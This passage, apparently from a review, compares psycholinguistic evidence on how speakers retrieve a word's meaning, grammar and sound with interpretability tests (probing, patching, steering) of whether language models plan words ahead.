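Dell and O'Seaghdha replied that the test was too weak to detect an effect on "goal". Activation has to travel from the sheep to "goat", and then from "goat" to the sounds it shares with "goal", and it weakens at each step. The word "sheet", which resembles the target itself, showed an effect of 88 ms. If "goat" is a tenth as active as "sheep" and the effect shrinks in proportion, "goal" would show an effect of about 9 ms, which an experiment like this could easily miss. The fraction is invented, but even an interactive model predicts only a small effect here.

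An unselected word should be easier to detect if it is almost as active as the selected one. *Lexical Selection and Phonological Encoding During Language Production* (Peterson and Savoy, 1998) therefore used pictures with two good names, such as a couch, which can also be called a sofa. Participants expected to name each picture, but occasionally a printed word appeared after it and they had to read that aloud instead. After seeing the couch, they read "soda", which sounds like "sofa", faster than an unrelated word, although most of them would have called the picture a couch. The sounds of both names seemed to be active at first, and later only those of the preferred name.

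Cascading explains both results with one mechanism, because a picture of a couch activates "sofa" far more than a picture of a sheep activates "goat". But Levelt suggested that speakers sometimes select both of two near-synonyms. If they do, cascading isn't needed to explain the results, and "goal", which sounds like "goat", showed no effect because nobody selects "goat" to name a sheep.

The two accounts make different predictions for words between these extremes. If activation cascades, the effect on sounds should grow steadily as the rejected word gets closer in meaning to the chosen one. If speakers occasionally select two lemmas, most related words should show no effect, and it should appear only when either name would be acceptable. The couch and the sheep are at opposite ends of this range, so they show that a speaker can prepare the sound of a word without saying it, but not how often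 that happens.

### Knowing a word's gender without its sound

Most people have known a word but been unable to say it. According to the staged theory, a speaker in this state has selected the lemma but failed to reach the form, and should therefore know the word's grammar. Italian is good for testing this because the gender of most nouns is unrelated to their meaning, so a speaker who knows the gender must know something about the word itself. For example, "sasso" is masculine and "pietra" is feminine, although both mean "stone".

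Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, read definitions of 54 nouns to 60 students in Trieste. Students who couldn't produce a noun had to guess its gender, its number of syllables and any letters they could. The researchers then told them the word and asked whether it was the one they had been looking for. They counted a yes as a "positive" tip-of-the-tongue state and a no as a "negative" one, and used the negative cases to measure guessing.

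In positive states, students got the gender right 84 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in negative ones. Remembering the final vowel can't fully explain this. Italian nouns ending in "-o" are mostly masculine and those ending in "-a" mostly feminine, but students still scored 80 percent on nouns whose endings don't reveal their gender. They also scored 80 percent when they could report nothing correct about the word's letters or its number of syllables. Speakers can evidently have grammatical information about a word without being able to report any of its sound.

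Caramazza and Miozzo (1997), in *The relation between syntactic and phonological knowledge in lexical access*, accepted this result but thought it tested the wrong prediction. A single word unit with separate links to gender and to sound would also let speakers retrieve either one without the other. A theory in which speakers must retrieve a word's grammar before its sound makes the stricter prediction that anyone who knows the first sound should also know the gender.

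Researchers asked 53 Italian speakers to name 152 uncommon things, such as a chariot or a bagpipe. When a word was on the tip of their tongue, speakers got its gender right 74 percent of the time and its first sound right 28 percent of the time, both above chance. The researchers calculated the correlation between getting the two right for each speaker, and the average was −0.085. The long questionnaire may have made people forget the sounds, so the researchers repeated the study with 42 speakers and only two questions. These speakers got the first sound right 57.5 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.034. The correlation did not differ significantly from zero in either study.

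A correlation of this kind is hard to interpret when people can get the gender right half the time by guessing. One can correct for this by assuming that people who didn't know the answer did as well as on words they had said they didn't know, or where they were thinking of a different word. These baseline rates in the second study were 50.1 percent for gender and 9 percent for the first sound. If *g* is the share of cases in which people really knew the gender, and *s* the share in which they knew the first sound, then

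0.678 = *g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.501, so *g* ≈ 0.35

0.575 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.090, so *s* ≈ 0.53

On this estimate, people knew the sound more often than the gender, so in at least 18 percent of cases they must have known the sound but not the gender. Caramazza and Miozzo found similar evidence in the Trieste data. Among students who got the gender wrong, 60 percent of those in positive states reported something correct about the sound, compared with 34 percent in negative states.

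Defenders of the staged theory replied that speakers may select a lemma without selecting its gender, which would make the theory consistent with this result. But if so, failing to report the gender no longer shows that the speaker failed to select the lemma. Tip-of-the-tongue states then support the separation of grammar from sound without showing which comes first.

### Forty milliseconds between grammar and sound

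Brain recordings can help show the order in which people retrieve a word's meaning, grammar and sound when they are speaking without difficulty. Before someone moves a hand, electrical activity over the motor areas becomes unequal between the two sides of the brain, in a way that depends on which hand will move. The lateralized readiness potential measures this difference, and it can show that a person has begun to prepare one hand even if that hand never moves.

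*Brain activity during speaking* (van Turennout, Hagoort and Brown, 1998) used this measure to compare grammatical gender with sound. *The Time Course of Grammatical and Phonological Processing During Speaking* (1999), by the same researchers, gives a fuller account. Sixteen Dutch speakers named colored pictures with short phrases such as "rode tafel" (red table). In half of the cases, a border appeared around the picture after 150 ms as the signal to do a button task before speaking. The noun's gender determined which hand to use, and its first sound determined whether to press the button.

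Suppose a speaker must use the left hand for Dutch nouns that take the article "de", and must press a button if the noun begins with "b" but not if it begins with "s". "Schoen", the Dutch word for shoe, takes "de" and begins with "s", so the speaker should not press. If the speaker retrieves the noun's gender before its first sound, the brain should start to prepare the left hand and then stop once the "s" is retrieved. If the sound comes first, the brain should not start preparing the hand.

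Even on trials where the person did not respond, the brain began preparing the correct hand, and this preparation became detectable 370 ms after the picture appeared. At 410 ms the recordings began to diverge from those of trials where the person pressed the button, and then returned slowly to the baseline. Van Turennout and colleagues concluded that speakers retrieved a word's grammatical gender about 40 ms before its first sound.

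People might instead have had both pieces of information at once and used the gender first because it determined which hand to prepare. To test this, the researchers reversed the instructions in a second experiment, so that the first sound determined the hand and the gender determined whether to press. If people always chose the hand first, preparation should again have appeared on trials without a response. None appeared, including among the eight people who took part in both experiments.

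This is better evidence that speakers retrieve a noun's gender before its first sound than the tip-of-the-tongue studies provide, but the phrase itself could partly explain the order. A Dutch speaker needs the noun's gender to choose between "rode" and "rood", the first word of the phrase, and doesn't need the noun's first sound until the second word. Someone who retrieves each thing when it is needed would get the gender first for this reason alone. Reversing the button instructions doesn't rule this out, because the phrase stayed the same.

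The 40 ms figure also measures when each kind of information began to affect the hand. Cascading models, too, allow grammar to begin before sound, as long as the two can then overlap. Van Turennout and colleagues wrote that their data don't show that speakers must finish the grammar of a phrase before they begin on its sounds.

### Slips of the tongue

Speech errors were the original evidence that speakers produce words in two steps. In some errors, whole words change places, as in Levelt's example "Examine the horse of the eyes", for "the eyes of the horse". The exchanged words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, usually sound nothing alike, and often come from different phrases. In other errors, sounds change places between words that are next to each other or nearly so, as in another of Levelt's examples, "face spood", for "space food". These words often differ in part of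 speech. According to Schriefers and colleagues, the traditional inference from this contrast is that speakers arrange words by their grammar at one level and sounds by their similarity at another.

When speakers say the wrong word, it sometimes resembles the intended word in meaning, like "shoulders" for "elbows", and sometimes in sound, like "mushroom" for "mustache". Dell and Reich (1981) found that many errors resemble the intended word in both, such as confusions between "lobster" and "oyster". A few of these would occur by chance, since words with related meanings sometimes happen to sound alike, but Dell and Reich found more than chance would produce.

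Some errors resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound, as in the previous section's example of "shark" and "sheep". Dell's model attributes these errors to feedback, while the staged theory attributes them to a monitor that tends to miss them.

The lexical bias effect has led to the same disagreement. When speakers swap sounds by mistake, the result is a real word more often than expected by chance. Baars, Motley and MacKay (1975) demonstrated this by provoking such errors in the laboratory. People who had to say "darn bore" were fairly likely to say "barn door", while those given "dart board" rarely said "bart doard". In Dell's network, the sounds of "barn" activate the word "barn" and get activation back from it, whereas "doard" has no word unit to support it.

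Baars and colleagues proposed that speakers have an editor that checks their words before they say them and lets real words through more easily. They found that the bias toward real words disappeared when all the surrounding items were invented words. This supports an editor because people can presumably change what they check for, but they can't easily switch off the connections between words and sounds. Dell (1986) found that the bias grew weaker when people had to speak sooner, as it should if activation needs time to travel back from sounds to words. But an editor with less time would also miss more invented words, so this result fits both explanations.

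### Choosing an article before the noun

Speakers of many languages must say an article before the noun that determines it, and what they need to know about the noun depends on the language. In German, once the number and case are clear, the gender is enough to choose "die" for "die Katze" (the cat). In Italian, the speaker also needs the first sound of the next word. Most masculine nouns take "il", as in "il treno" (the train), but "zaino" (backpack) takes "lo". Putting "piccolo" (small) before "zaino" changes the article to "il", as in "il piccolo zaino" (the small backpack).

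Languages differ in whether the gender of a distractor noun slows speakers down, as Bürki, Besana and colleagues describe in *Representation and selection of determiners with phonological variants*. German speakers who name a cat as "die Katze" are slower when the printed distractor is a noun of another gender, presumably because that noun activates a different article. Miozzo and Caramazza (1999) found no such delay in Italian. They argued that Italian speakers can't choose the article until they know the sound that follows it, and by then the distractor's gender no longer has an influence. Schriefers and Teruel (2000), in *Grammatical gender in noun phrase production*, call the two groups early-selection and late-selection languages.

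The argument depends on the absence of an effect, which could have other causes. *Grammatical gender processing in romance languages* (Paolieri, Lotto and colleagues, 2010) found an effect of gender in Italian and Spanish when people named pictures using nouns without articles. People were slower when the distractor had the same gender as the picture's name, the opposite of the German pattern. Gender can therefore affect naming in these languages even when no article depends on it. The result is also evidence against the staged theory's assumption that people don't select a noun's gender when they say the noun by itself.

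English has no grammatical gender, but the choice between "a" and "an" allows a similar test. The article in "a purple elephant" depends only on the first sound of "purple". Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010) found that people took longer to begin "a purple elephant" than "a purple giraffe". "Elephant" alone would take "an", which seems to have interfered with choosing "a". If so, the noun's first sound was already active before speakers said the article, which comes two words earlier.

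This is the clearest evidence here that speakers can have information about a word's sound well before they say it, and that this information can affect the words leading up to it. But the experiment measures only the delay before speech begins. Speakers may have selected the lemma for "elephant" long before then, so the result is compatible with a strict order of stages within each word. It does argue against the idea that speakers retrieve a noun's sound only when they reach it.

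### How far ahead speakers plan

Ferreira and Swets (2002) studied planning over a whole sentence, rather than a three-word phrase like "the purple elephant", by having people answer addition problems aloud. Participants gave the sum alone, at the start of a sentence ("Forty-three is the answer"), or at the end ("The answer is forty-three"). Someone who plans only a word or two ahead could start saying "The answer is" immediately and work out the sum while speaking. For such a speaker, a hard problem should delay the start of the sentence only when the sum comes first.

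Without time pressure, hard problems delayed the start of the sentence just as much when the sum came last as when it came first, so people apparently worked out the whole answer before speaking. When Ferreira and Swets imposed a deadline, hard problems still delayed the start, but they also made the sentence take longer to say, so people were doing some of the work while talking. How far ahead people plan seems to depend partly on what the situation demands.

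An important limitation is that participants might have settled on the number 43 before speaking and retrieved the words "forty-three" only later. The first part of the sentence was also the same on every trial, so they had little to gain from starting it early. The experiment measures how far ahead people commit to a message, which may be no more specific than what this reference calls a concept.

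Speech errors suggest that how far ahead speakers plan depends on the kind of information. A speaker who says "Examine the horse of the eyes" must have had both nouns available before saying the first. Words can switch places across phrases and sometimes across clauses, while sounds usually switch within a phrase, between words at most one or two apart. Speakers therefore seem to choose words further ahead than they prepare their sounds. Van Turennout and colleagues called the exact size of the units in which speakers plan words and sounds an open question, but noted that most theories predict small units that differ between levels.

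### Agreement on the parts, disagreement on the sequence

Few researchers in this literature doubt that a word's meaning and grammar are separable from its sound. Even Caramazza and Miozzo, who reject the lemma, call the two-stage view of word retrieval "as close to a universally shared position as anything is in cognitive science". The support comes from methods with different weaknesses. The objections to distractor experiments don't apply to evidence from students who know that a word is feminine but can't report any of its letters, or from speech errors in which two nouns switch places.

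Researchers also broadly agree that the processing of meaning usually starts first, and more direct recordings from the brain fit this picture. In *Sequential processing of lexical, grammatical, and phonological information within Broca's area*, Sahin, Pinker and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside a brain region important for speech while people read words or changed their form, for example from present to past. They found activity related to the word's identity at about 200 ms, to grammar at about 320 ms and to sound at about 450 ms. But these people read the words from a screen instead of finding them from a meaning, and "grammar" here meant tense and number, so one can't simply combine these times with the 370 and 410 ms for Dutch gender and sound.

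Researchers still disagree about whether each step must finish before the next can begin. *The speaking brain*, a commentary on the recordings by Sahin and colleagues, notes that researchers agree on the steps from intention to speech but not on their timing or on whether later steps influence earlier ones. An average lead of 40 or 100 ms can't settle this, because averages can show a clear order when the steps overlap on every trial, or overlap when they never do. Results are most informative when they test something a theory rules out, as the staged theory rules out activating the sounds of an unselected word. The "soda" result is the best evidence that those sounds can become active, although the "goal" result is the best evidence that they usually don't.

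## Turning the speaker experiments into tests on models

When a speaker names a couch, an experimenter can time the answer but has to infer whether the word "sofa" was also active. A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so there is no naming time to measure, but an experimenter can record all of its activations and change any of them. Researchers can therefore study the same questions in models by measuring and changing activations instead of timing answers.

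### What carries over

The basic idea of selecting a word seems to apply to models. In most theories of speaking, a speaker selects a word by activating an element that is always present in a network, and that element then shapes the utterance. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that language models also work this way. That doesn't mean models have the stages that some theories propose. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) points out in *Before the Word* that a model lacks the separate stage for word forms found in those theories.

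Models have no naming times, so experimenters have to measure interference as a fall in the probability of the right word. They also have to put the distractor in the text, since they can't play it 150 ms before a picture. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that priming doesn't carry over naturally, because models have no concept of time. It describes a study that placed a related word before a sentence with a blank, which BERT, an older model, had to fill. The related word made the correct word more likely when the sentence left many answers open, but less likely when the sentence already pointed to one.

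A word in the prompt also stays there, so the model can look back at it and copy it. This may be why repeating a word influenced ChatGPT more than using a synonym did in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023). In one analysis, ChatGPT chose the less common meaning of an ambiguous word 53 percent of the time after a sentence that used the word in that sense, and 38 percent of the time after a sentence with a synonym. The 38 percent rate did not differ reliably from the rate with no such sentence.

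Models work with tokens and never pronounce anything, so "sound" can only mean what they have learned about pronunciation from text, which includes whether a word begins with a vowel sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, invented tokens and varied only this property, which shifted the model's choice between "a" and "an". A distractor cannot change a single property of a word in a speaker's mind this cleanly.

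### Earlier layers and earlier positions

"Before" means earlier in time for a speaker, but in a model it can mean an earlier layer at the same position or an earlier position in the text. Suppose a model is completing "She lay down on the". If furniture features appear at "the" in layer 10 and a "couch" feature appears there in layer 25, the model has gone from category to word while computing a single token. It could do this for every token without planning ahead. If the furniture features appear at "lay" and the "couch" feature appears only at "the", the model committed to a category several words early and to a specific word later. Only this second pattern shows that a plan for a later word began as a category.

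The two kinds of order also constrain each other, because attention at a given layer can read only what earlier positions computed before that layer. If the model works out "couch" in layer 30 at "lay", the first 30 layers at "down" can't use it. Feedback from sound to word choice would also look different in a model, because information within one position moves only upward through the layers. Sound could influence the choice only if later layers revised it after earlier layers had represented the sound.

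An experiment by Cárdenas Piepereit shows how much the answer can depend on which activations are tested. The experiment took activations from descriptions of 200 objects, inserted them into a second prompt that asked for the name of "this object", and measured the log-probability of the correct name. For comparison, it also used descriptions of unrelated objects and of one object close in meaning. If the correct description gives the name a higher log-probability than the unrelated ones do, but no higher than the close one does, the activations probably carry only a category.

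In Phi-3-mini, a small model with 32 layers, copying the activations for the whole description at layer 24 gave exactly this result. The name was about three times as likely with the correct description as with unrelated ones (an advantage of 1.11 nats), but the advantage over the close description was only 0.03 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Copying only the last word of the prompt at the same layer gave an advantage of 13.11 nats over unrelated objects and 4.28 nats over the close one, which makes the name about 70 times as likely as with the close object's activations. At layer 16, the last word carried almost nothing, while the description still held information about the particular object. That information had apparently moved to the last word by layer 24. Whether the model seems to have a category or a particular object in mind at layer 24 therefore depends on which activations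 are copied.

Ma and Rui saw a similar shift in Gemma-3-27B, where control over the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. They therefore identify a planning site by both its layer and its position.

Layer numbers aren't comparable across models either. *surprisal is Not a Theory* tracked the probability of likely sentence endings through three models of similar size. It rose gradually in Pythia but changed sharply at the end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. So a result at two-thirds depth in one model is a poor guide to where a corresponding step would be in another.

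### Matching experiments to tests

The table gives a model version of each main experiment on speakers. Every test needs to specify both a layer and a position.

| Experiment with speakers | Test on a model | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Interference from distractors | Put a competitor in the prompt, or steer toward it, as the model approaches "couch" | Words similar in meaning and words similar in form have effects at different sites |
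| Tip-of-the-tongue states | Find cases where the coming noun can't be read from the activations, and try to read its gender | The gender is readable without the noun |
| Mediated priming | As the model approaches "couch", check for "soda", which resembles the synonym "sofa" | The form of an unused synonym is active |
| Choice of determiner | Change the planned noun's sound or gender and see whether the article changes | The article follows a noun the model has not yet written |
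| Recordings of hand preparation | Look for the noun's gender and first letter separately, then intervene on each | One begins to affect the output at an earlier site |
| Slips of the tongue | Push the activations partway from one word toward another | The errors resemble the intended word in meaning, form or both |

A probe may fail to read a noun from the model's activations only because the probe is too weak, whereas a speaker who can't produce a word has certainly failed to retrieve it. A stricter version of the tip-of-the-tongue test would therefore also require that the model fail to produce the noun.

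Materials for interference tests can come almost directly from studies of speakers. *Picture-word interference in language production studies* (2023) gives each German target one distractor similar in meaning and one similar in sound, each with its own unrelated control. For example, "Spinne" (spider) is paired with "Ameise" (ant) and "Spitzel" (spy). Tests on models have mostly followed the Stroop task instead, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells another color. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave 11 models new definitions for familiar words and measured how much the usual meaning still influenced the answer. This influence increased by 0.086 nats for each additional nat of strength in the usual meaning. The result demonstrates competition between two answers, but the answers differ in both meaning and word, so it doesn't identify the level at which they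 compete.

The versions with pictures are harder to interpret. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed models 100 images of color words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" One model, Kosmos-2, never reported the ink color. The question was deliberately ambiguous, so a model that answers with the written word may have taken the question to be asking for that word, rather than suffered interference. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) placed words over pictures to test CLIP. CLIP matches images with text and doesn't have to produce a name, so interference there is weak evidence about the steps of word production.

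### Words that models know but don't produce

The tip-of-the-tongue experiment has been adapted most closely. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions of English and Chinese words and counted a failure only if a model missed the word in all 21 attempts. Qwen2.5-72B kept answering "isolationism" to a definition of "unilateralism", although it chose the right word from four options. When told the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

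Across all the English failures that the researchers could classify clearly, the models succeeded on 11.2 percent of plain retries, 61.6 percent of retries with the correct first letter, and 4.8 percent of retries with a wrong letter. The first letters of invented words almost never led the models to produce those words. Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the correct letter helped the model retrieve a word it had almost reached or merely narrowed a search for words that fit the definition. Only the first possibility resembles the case in staged theories where a speaker has the lemma without the form.

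Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the correct answer to factual questions. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. They excluded single-token answers, because the cue would have given away the whole answer. Even in longer answers, a token can reveal much more than the first sound experimenters give speakers.

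Neither study tested whether a model can identify the grammatical properties of a word it can't produce. Chinese would allow such a test, because its nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". After a model fails to name a noun from its definition, a researcher could ask it for the measure word. A correct answer would be informative only if the measure word can't be inferred from the noun's meaning, since the definition already gives that meaning.

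### Separating a word from its category

Suppose an intervention makes "couch" more likely. It may have promoted the concept, which "couch" shares with "sofa", or the word itself. One way to distinguish these is to measure the word's share of its category before and after the intervention:

specificity of *w* within *C* = P(*w*) / P(*C*)

Here P(*C*) is the total probability of every word in the category. In this invented example, the category contains only the two synonyms.

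| | P(couch) | P(sofa) | P(*C*) | P(couch) / P(*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6% | 4% | 10% | 0.60 |
| After, if only the concept moved | 45% | 30% | 75% | 0.60 |
| After, if the word moved | 72% | 3% | 75% | 0.96 |

The probability of "couch" rises sharply in both cases, so that number alone can't distinguish them. Logarithms separate the two contributions:

change in log P(*w*) = change in log P(*C*) + change in log [P(*w*) / P(*C*)]

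If the intervention promotes only the concept, the log-probability of "couch" rises by 2.01 nats, all from the category. If it also promotes the word, the rise is 2.48 nats, with 2.01 from the category and 0.47 from the word's larger share of the category's probability. An intervention can promote a concept and a word at once, and the measure separates their contributions.

The calculation assumes that nothing else affects the choice within the category, which can easily be false. An intervention that turns the scene toward psychoanalysis would favor "couch" over "sofa", because patients traditionally lie on an analyst's couch, so the share would rise even if only the topic had changed. An intervention may also make the model favor likely words more strongly in general. Doubling all of its scores before softmax would change the odds of "couch" against "sofa" from 6:4 to 36:16, and the share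 from 0.60 to 0.69, without adding information about either word.

A constant share can be misleading too. The intervention might equally strengthen separate features for "couch" and "sofa". Or the model might commit to "couch" in 60 out of 100 continuations and to "sofa" in the other 40. Counting the final words would give "couch" a share of 0.60, although the model had chosen an exact word each time. This second problem is especially likely when the planned word is several tokens away, because researchers then usually have to estimate its probability by sampling many continuations. They should compare continuations from the same intermediate text as well as the overall counts.

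The measure also needs controls for damage to the model and for effects that an intervention in any direction would produce, like those in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). That paper compares each intervention with a random one of the same size and tests whether the real one spoils correct answers about a third concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective method scored 0.56 for the intended change and spoiled 21 percent of those answers, while the weakest scored 0.16 and spoiled 6 percent. A method that scores well on specificity might likewise disrupt the model's other behavior.

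### Other explanations to rule out

Frequent words start with an advantage. "Sofa" is more common than "settee", so an intervention that only weakens the context's influence could raise the probability of "sofa" and look as though it had promoted that specific word. Comparing words of similar frequency helps, as does measuring each word's probability without the intervention. In its analysis of interference, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* controls for frequency, the model's prior preference and how the words split into tokens.

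Words with several tokens cause a different problem. The probability of "corkscrew" in Llama 3.1 is the probability of "c", times that of "orks" after "c", times that of "crew" after both. Raising the probability of "c" therefore also raises the probability of "corkscrew" and every other word that starts with that token. Sok and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was highest at the first token of an answer and dropped sharply afterward, so most of the choice may happen at a token that several words share. The safest comparisons use single-token words, although this excludes many rarer words.

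A steering vector can also encode more than the concept it is named after. If every example used to build a "furniture" vector contains the word "couch", adding the vector may promote that word instead of the concept. Building the vector in one language and testing it in another avoids much of this problem. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) did this for antonyms. Its concept vectors made the model more likely to give an antonym, and the prompt determined the language of the answer.

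*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) used the same precaution on a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The researchers used Chinese text to identify the subnetworks that handle words about money, then sent English text through them. Money words became 3.6 times as likely as they were with randomly chosen subnetworks, but the model did not write about money. A change in next-token probability may therefore never show up in the text.

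The generated text can also amplify a small change, since each word depends on the earlier ones. In the same work, steering only the first token toward digits raised the share of digits in the output from 8.5 to 21 percent. Steering the first four tokens raised it to 60 percent, compared with 79 percent for steering every token. The digits already written made further digits more likely. Similarly, if steering toward "couch" first makes a model write "living room", those words may produce "couch" without any lasting internal plan. One can check this by repeating the test with the intermediate words held fixed. If the effect disappears, it depended on the text.

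*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets aside two more kinds of cases as ambiguous. In one, the supposedly planned word is already in the prompt, so the model may be attending to it there. In the other, steering turns the output into nonsense, which would remove the word whether or not the model had planned it.

### The pairs a decisive test needs

To identify the level of a commitment, a test needs pairs of words that are alike at one level and differ at another. Three kinds of pair would distinguish the main possibilities. "Couch" and "sofa" have the same meaning but different forms. "Night" and "fight" belong to the same form category but differ in meaning. "Accountant" and "accountants" are the same word with different inflections. The table shows what should happen if an intervention promotes one member of each pair at a given level.

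| What the intervention changes | "couch" and "sofa" | "night" and "fight" | "accountant" and "accountants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Both rise | One rises | Both rise |
| The rhyme family | One rises | Both rise | One rises |
| The lemma | One rises | One rises | Both rise |
| The exact form | One rises | One rises | One rises |

Each row has a different pattern, and leaving out any of the pairs would make two rows identical. A concept would look like a lemma without the synonyms, a rhyme family would look like an exact form without the rhymes, and a lemma would look like an exact form without the inflections. The context must allow both members of a pair. If the sentence already requires a singular, "accountants" can't become more likely, whatever the model has planned. Researchers would also need to run the test at several layers and positions, because one site could hold a concept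 while another holds a word.

No study appears to have tested all three kinds of pair in one model. Cárdenas Piepereit came closest to testing category against word, but the comparison objects differed from the targets in both meaning and name, so the 4.28-nat advantage could reflect either a specific concept or a specific word. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also compares a target with a closely related word, though not an exact synonym, and uses another model to judge whether steering changed the meaning of a passage or merely inserted the target.

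Other studies supply parts of the test. The antonym vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance* come close to the first pair, since words in two languages can share a meaning but not a form. Kim and Lee varied sound without varying meaning, but they changed only one feature at a time, such as an opening vowel in English or a final consonant in Korean, and never a whole rhyme. For inflection, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense or aspect of verbs and checked that the rest of the meaning stayed the same. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes in Llama-3-8B predicted inflection about equally well at every depth, while their score for the word's identity fell from 0.86 at the bottom to 0.57 at the top. A model can evidently keep a word's inflection and identity partly separate, but those probes were tested on words already in the text, and the model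 might represent a planned word differently.

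## Reading future words and topics from activations

Much of the early evidence that models commit in advance to what they will write comes from observation. Researchers record the activations at one point in a text and, without changing them, try to predict what the model will write later. They can try to predict anything from a topic to exact tokens. But the model may not use the information they find, and what they find depends heavily on the tool.

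### Words beyond the next one

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well tokens beyond the next one can be predicted from a single hidden state. One method, a linear approximation, multiplies the state by a trained matrix to estimate what the model will compute at a later position, and so which token it will output there. Another copies the state into an unrelated prompt and runs the model from there. The new prompt doesn't contain the original text, so if the continuation matches the original, the information probably came from the copied state.

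For example, the state at "Statue" in a travel guide might reveal both "of" and "Liberty". That need not involve a plan, since "Statue of Liberty" is a fixed phrase. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call their result planning.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two reasons why a state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps predict the next token happens to help with later ones too. In "Someone who handles financial records is", understanding "financial" helps the model predict "records", and the same information later helps it predict "accountant", so it would be a breadcrumb. Working out "accountant" at "records" would be pre-caching, because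 the model can predict "is" there without knowing the profession.

Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to the prediction. Wu and colleagues removed this influence with "myopic" training, in which each position learns only from its own next-token errors. The advantage of a normally trained model over a myopic one estimates how much the model gains from pre-caching. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, their results fit the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

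A breadcrumb still counts as a forward commitment in the sense used here if it helps cause the later word. The distinction is about why the information is there, and either kind could be as vague as a topic or as specific as a word.

### Whole answers and paragraphs

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues extended probing from a few tokens to the whole response. They studied eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained probes only on activations from the prompt. The probes had one hidden layer, which makes them somewhat more flexible than linear probes. The researchers chose six attributes of the response that its first token could not reveal.

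| Kind of attribute | What the probes predicted | Layers where they did best | Hidden units they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The length of the response; the number of reasoning steps | Middle | About 16 |
| Content | The animal in a story; the answer to a multiple-choice question after an explanation | Late | About 32 |
| Behavior | Whether an answer would be correct; whether a verdict on a statement would match the facts | All but the first few | About 8 |

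The probes did better than chance on all six attributes, and still did on a different dataset for the same task. Within each model family, predictions of structure and content improved with model size. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, however, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

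One explanation is that models have plans they can't report. But the probe could also be predicting length partly from the type of question. Anyone can tell from the requests alone that listing all fifty US states will take a longer answer than naming the capital of France. The probe could therefore predict length well even if the model had no representation of how long its answer would be.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for the animal and for answer correctness at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then writes more locally, and that the accumulated text later makes the outcome clearer. But they trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so accuracy would also fall in the middle if the model kept the same information in a different form while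 writing.

The animal is the attribute closest to a planned word, but the probe only had to choose among four animals. If the four included "dog" and "fox", the probe could tell them apart by detecting whether the story would involve a pet or a wild animal. It would still output "fox" for the wild animal, because that is one of the labels the researchers gave it.

Pochinkov (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for something less specific, the topic of the next paragraph. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, he took the residual stream of a model about to begin a new paragraph and tried to decode the topic with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has a model put it into words. A paragraph break is a favorable place to find the topic because the model has to choose the paragraph's first word there. The topic helps with that choice, so it may be only a breadcrumb. The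 preceding text also narrows down the topic, since a paragraph on the causes of a war often leads to one on its course. The decoded topic would have to be more accurate than a guess from the earlier paragraphs to show that the activations contain a commitment.

### Swapping the animal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple stories and asked models to continue each with one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the responses that introduced one of the four most common animals, typically at least 600 responses, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. It was close to 0.6 for the 8B and 32B versions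 of Qwen-3 and below 0.5 for the other Qwen-3 models.

They then paired each prompt with a second one that had produced a different animal. Suppose a story about washing a car led to a fox and a story about a pond led to a duck. The researchers would copy the pond prompt's activations at its last token into the car prompt, at every layer. If those activations determined the animal, the car story should then introduce a duck. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases for every model tested, and in more than 70 percent the animal did not change.

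This is strong evidence against the idea that the model chooses an animal by the end of the prompt, stores the choice at the last token and uses it later. The probe and the model may instead be using the same clues. For example, mentioning a pond makes a duck more likely, and the probe can detect the pond in the activations. The model can use the earlier mention of the pond when it reaches the word for the animal, without having chosen a duck beforehand.

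The experiment doesn't completely rule out an early choice. The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so a choice stored at an earlier token, or spread over several, would have remained. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features were involved, a large effect would require changing all of them. They also tested only one of the six attributes, so the model might still determine the length of a response or its answer to a question in advance.

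The patches changed the animal more often than they produced the intended one, so some of them produced an animal from neither prompt. These patches might have transferred a broader category, such as small wild animals, or they might only have disrupted the original choice.

Hanna and Ameisen have a second reason to doubt that the model planned the animal. One continuation reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could have written everything before "fox" before selecting an animal. Even if it had selected the fox early, the choice would have had no visible effect on the preceding words, so there would be no backward planning.

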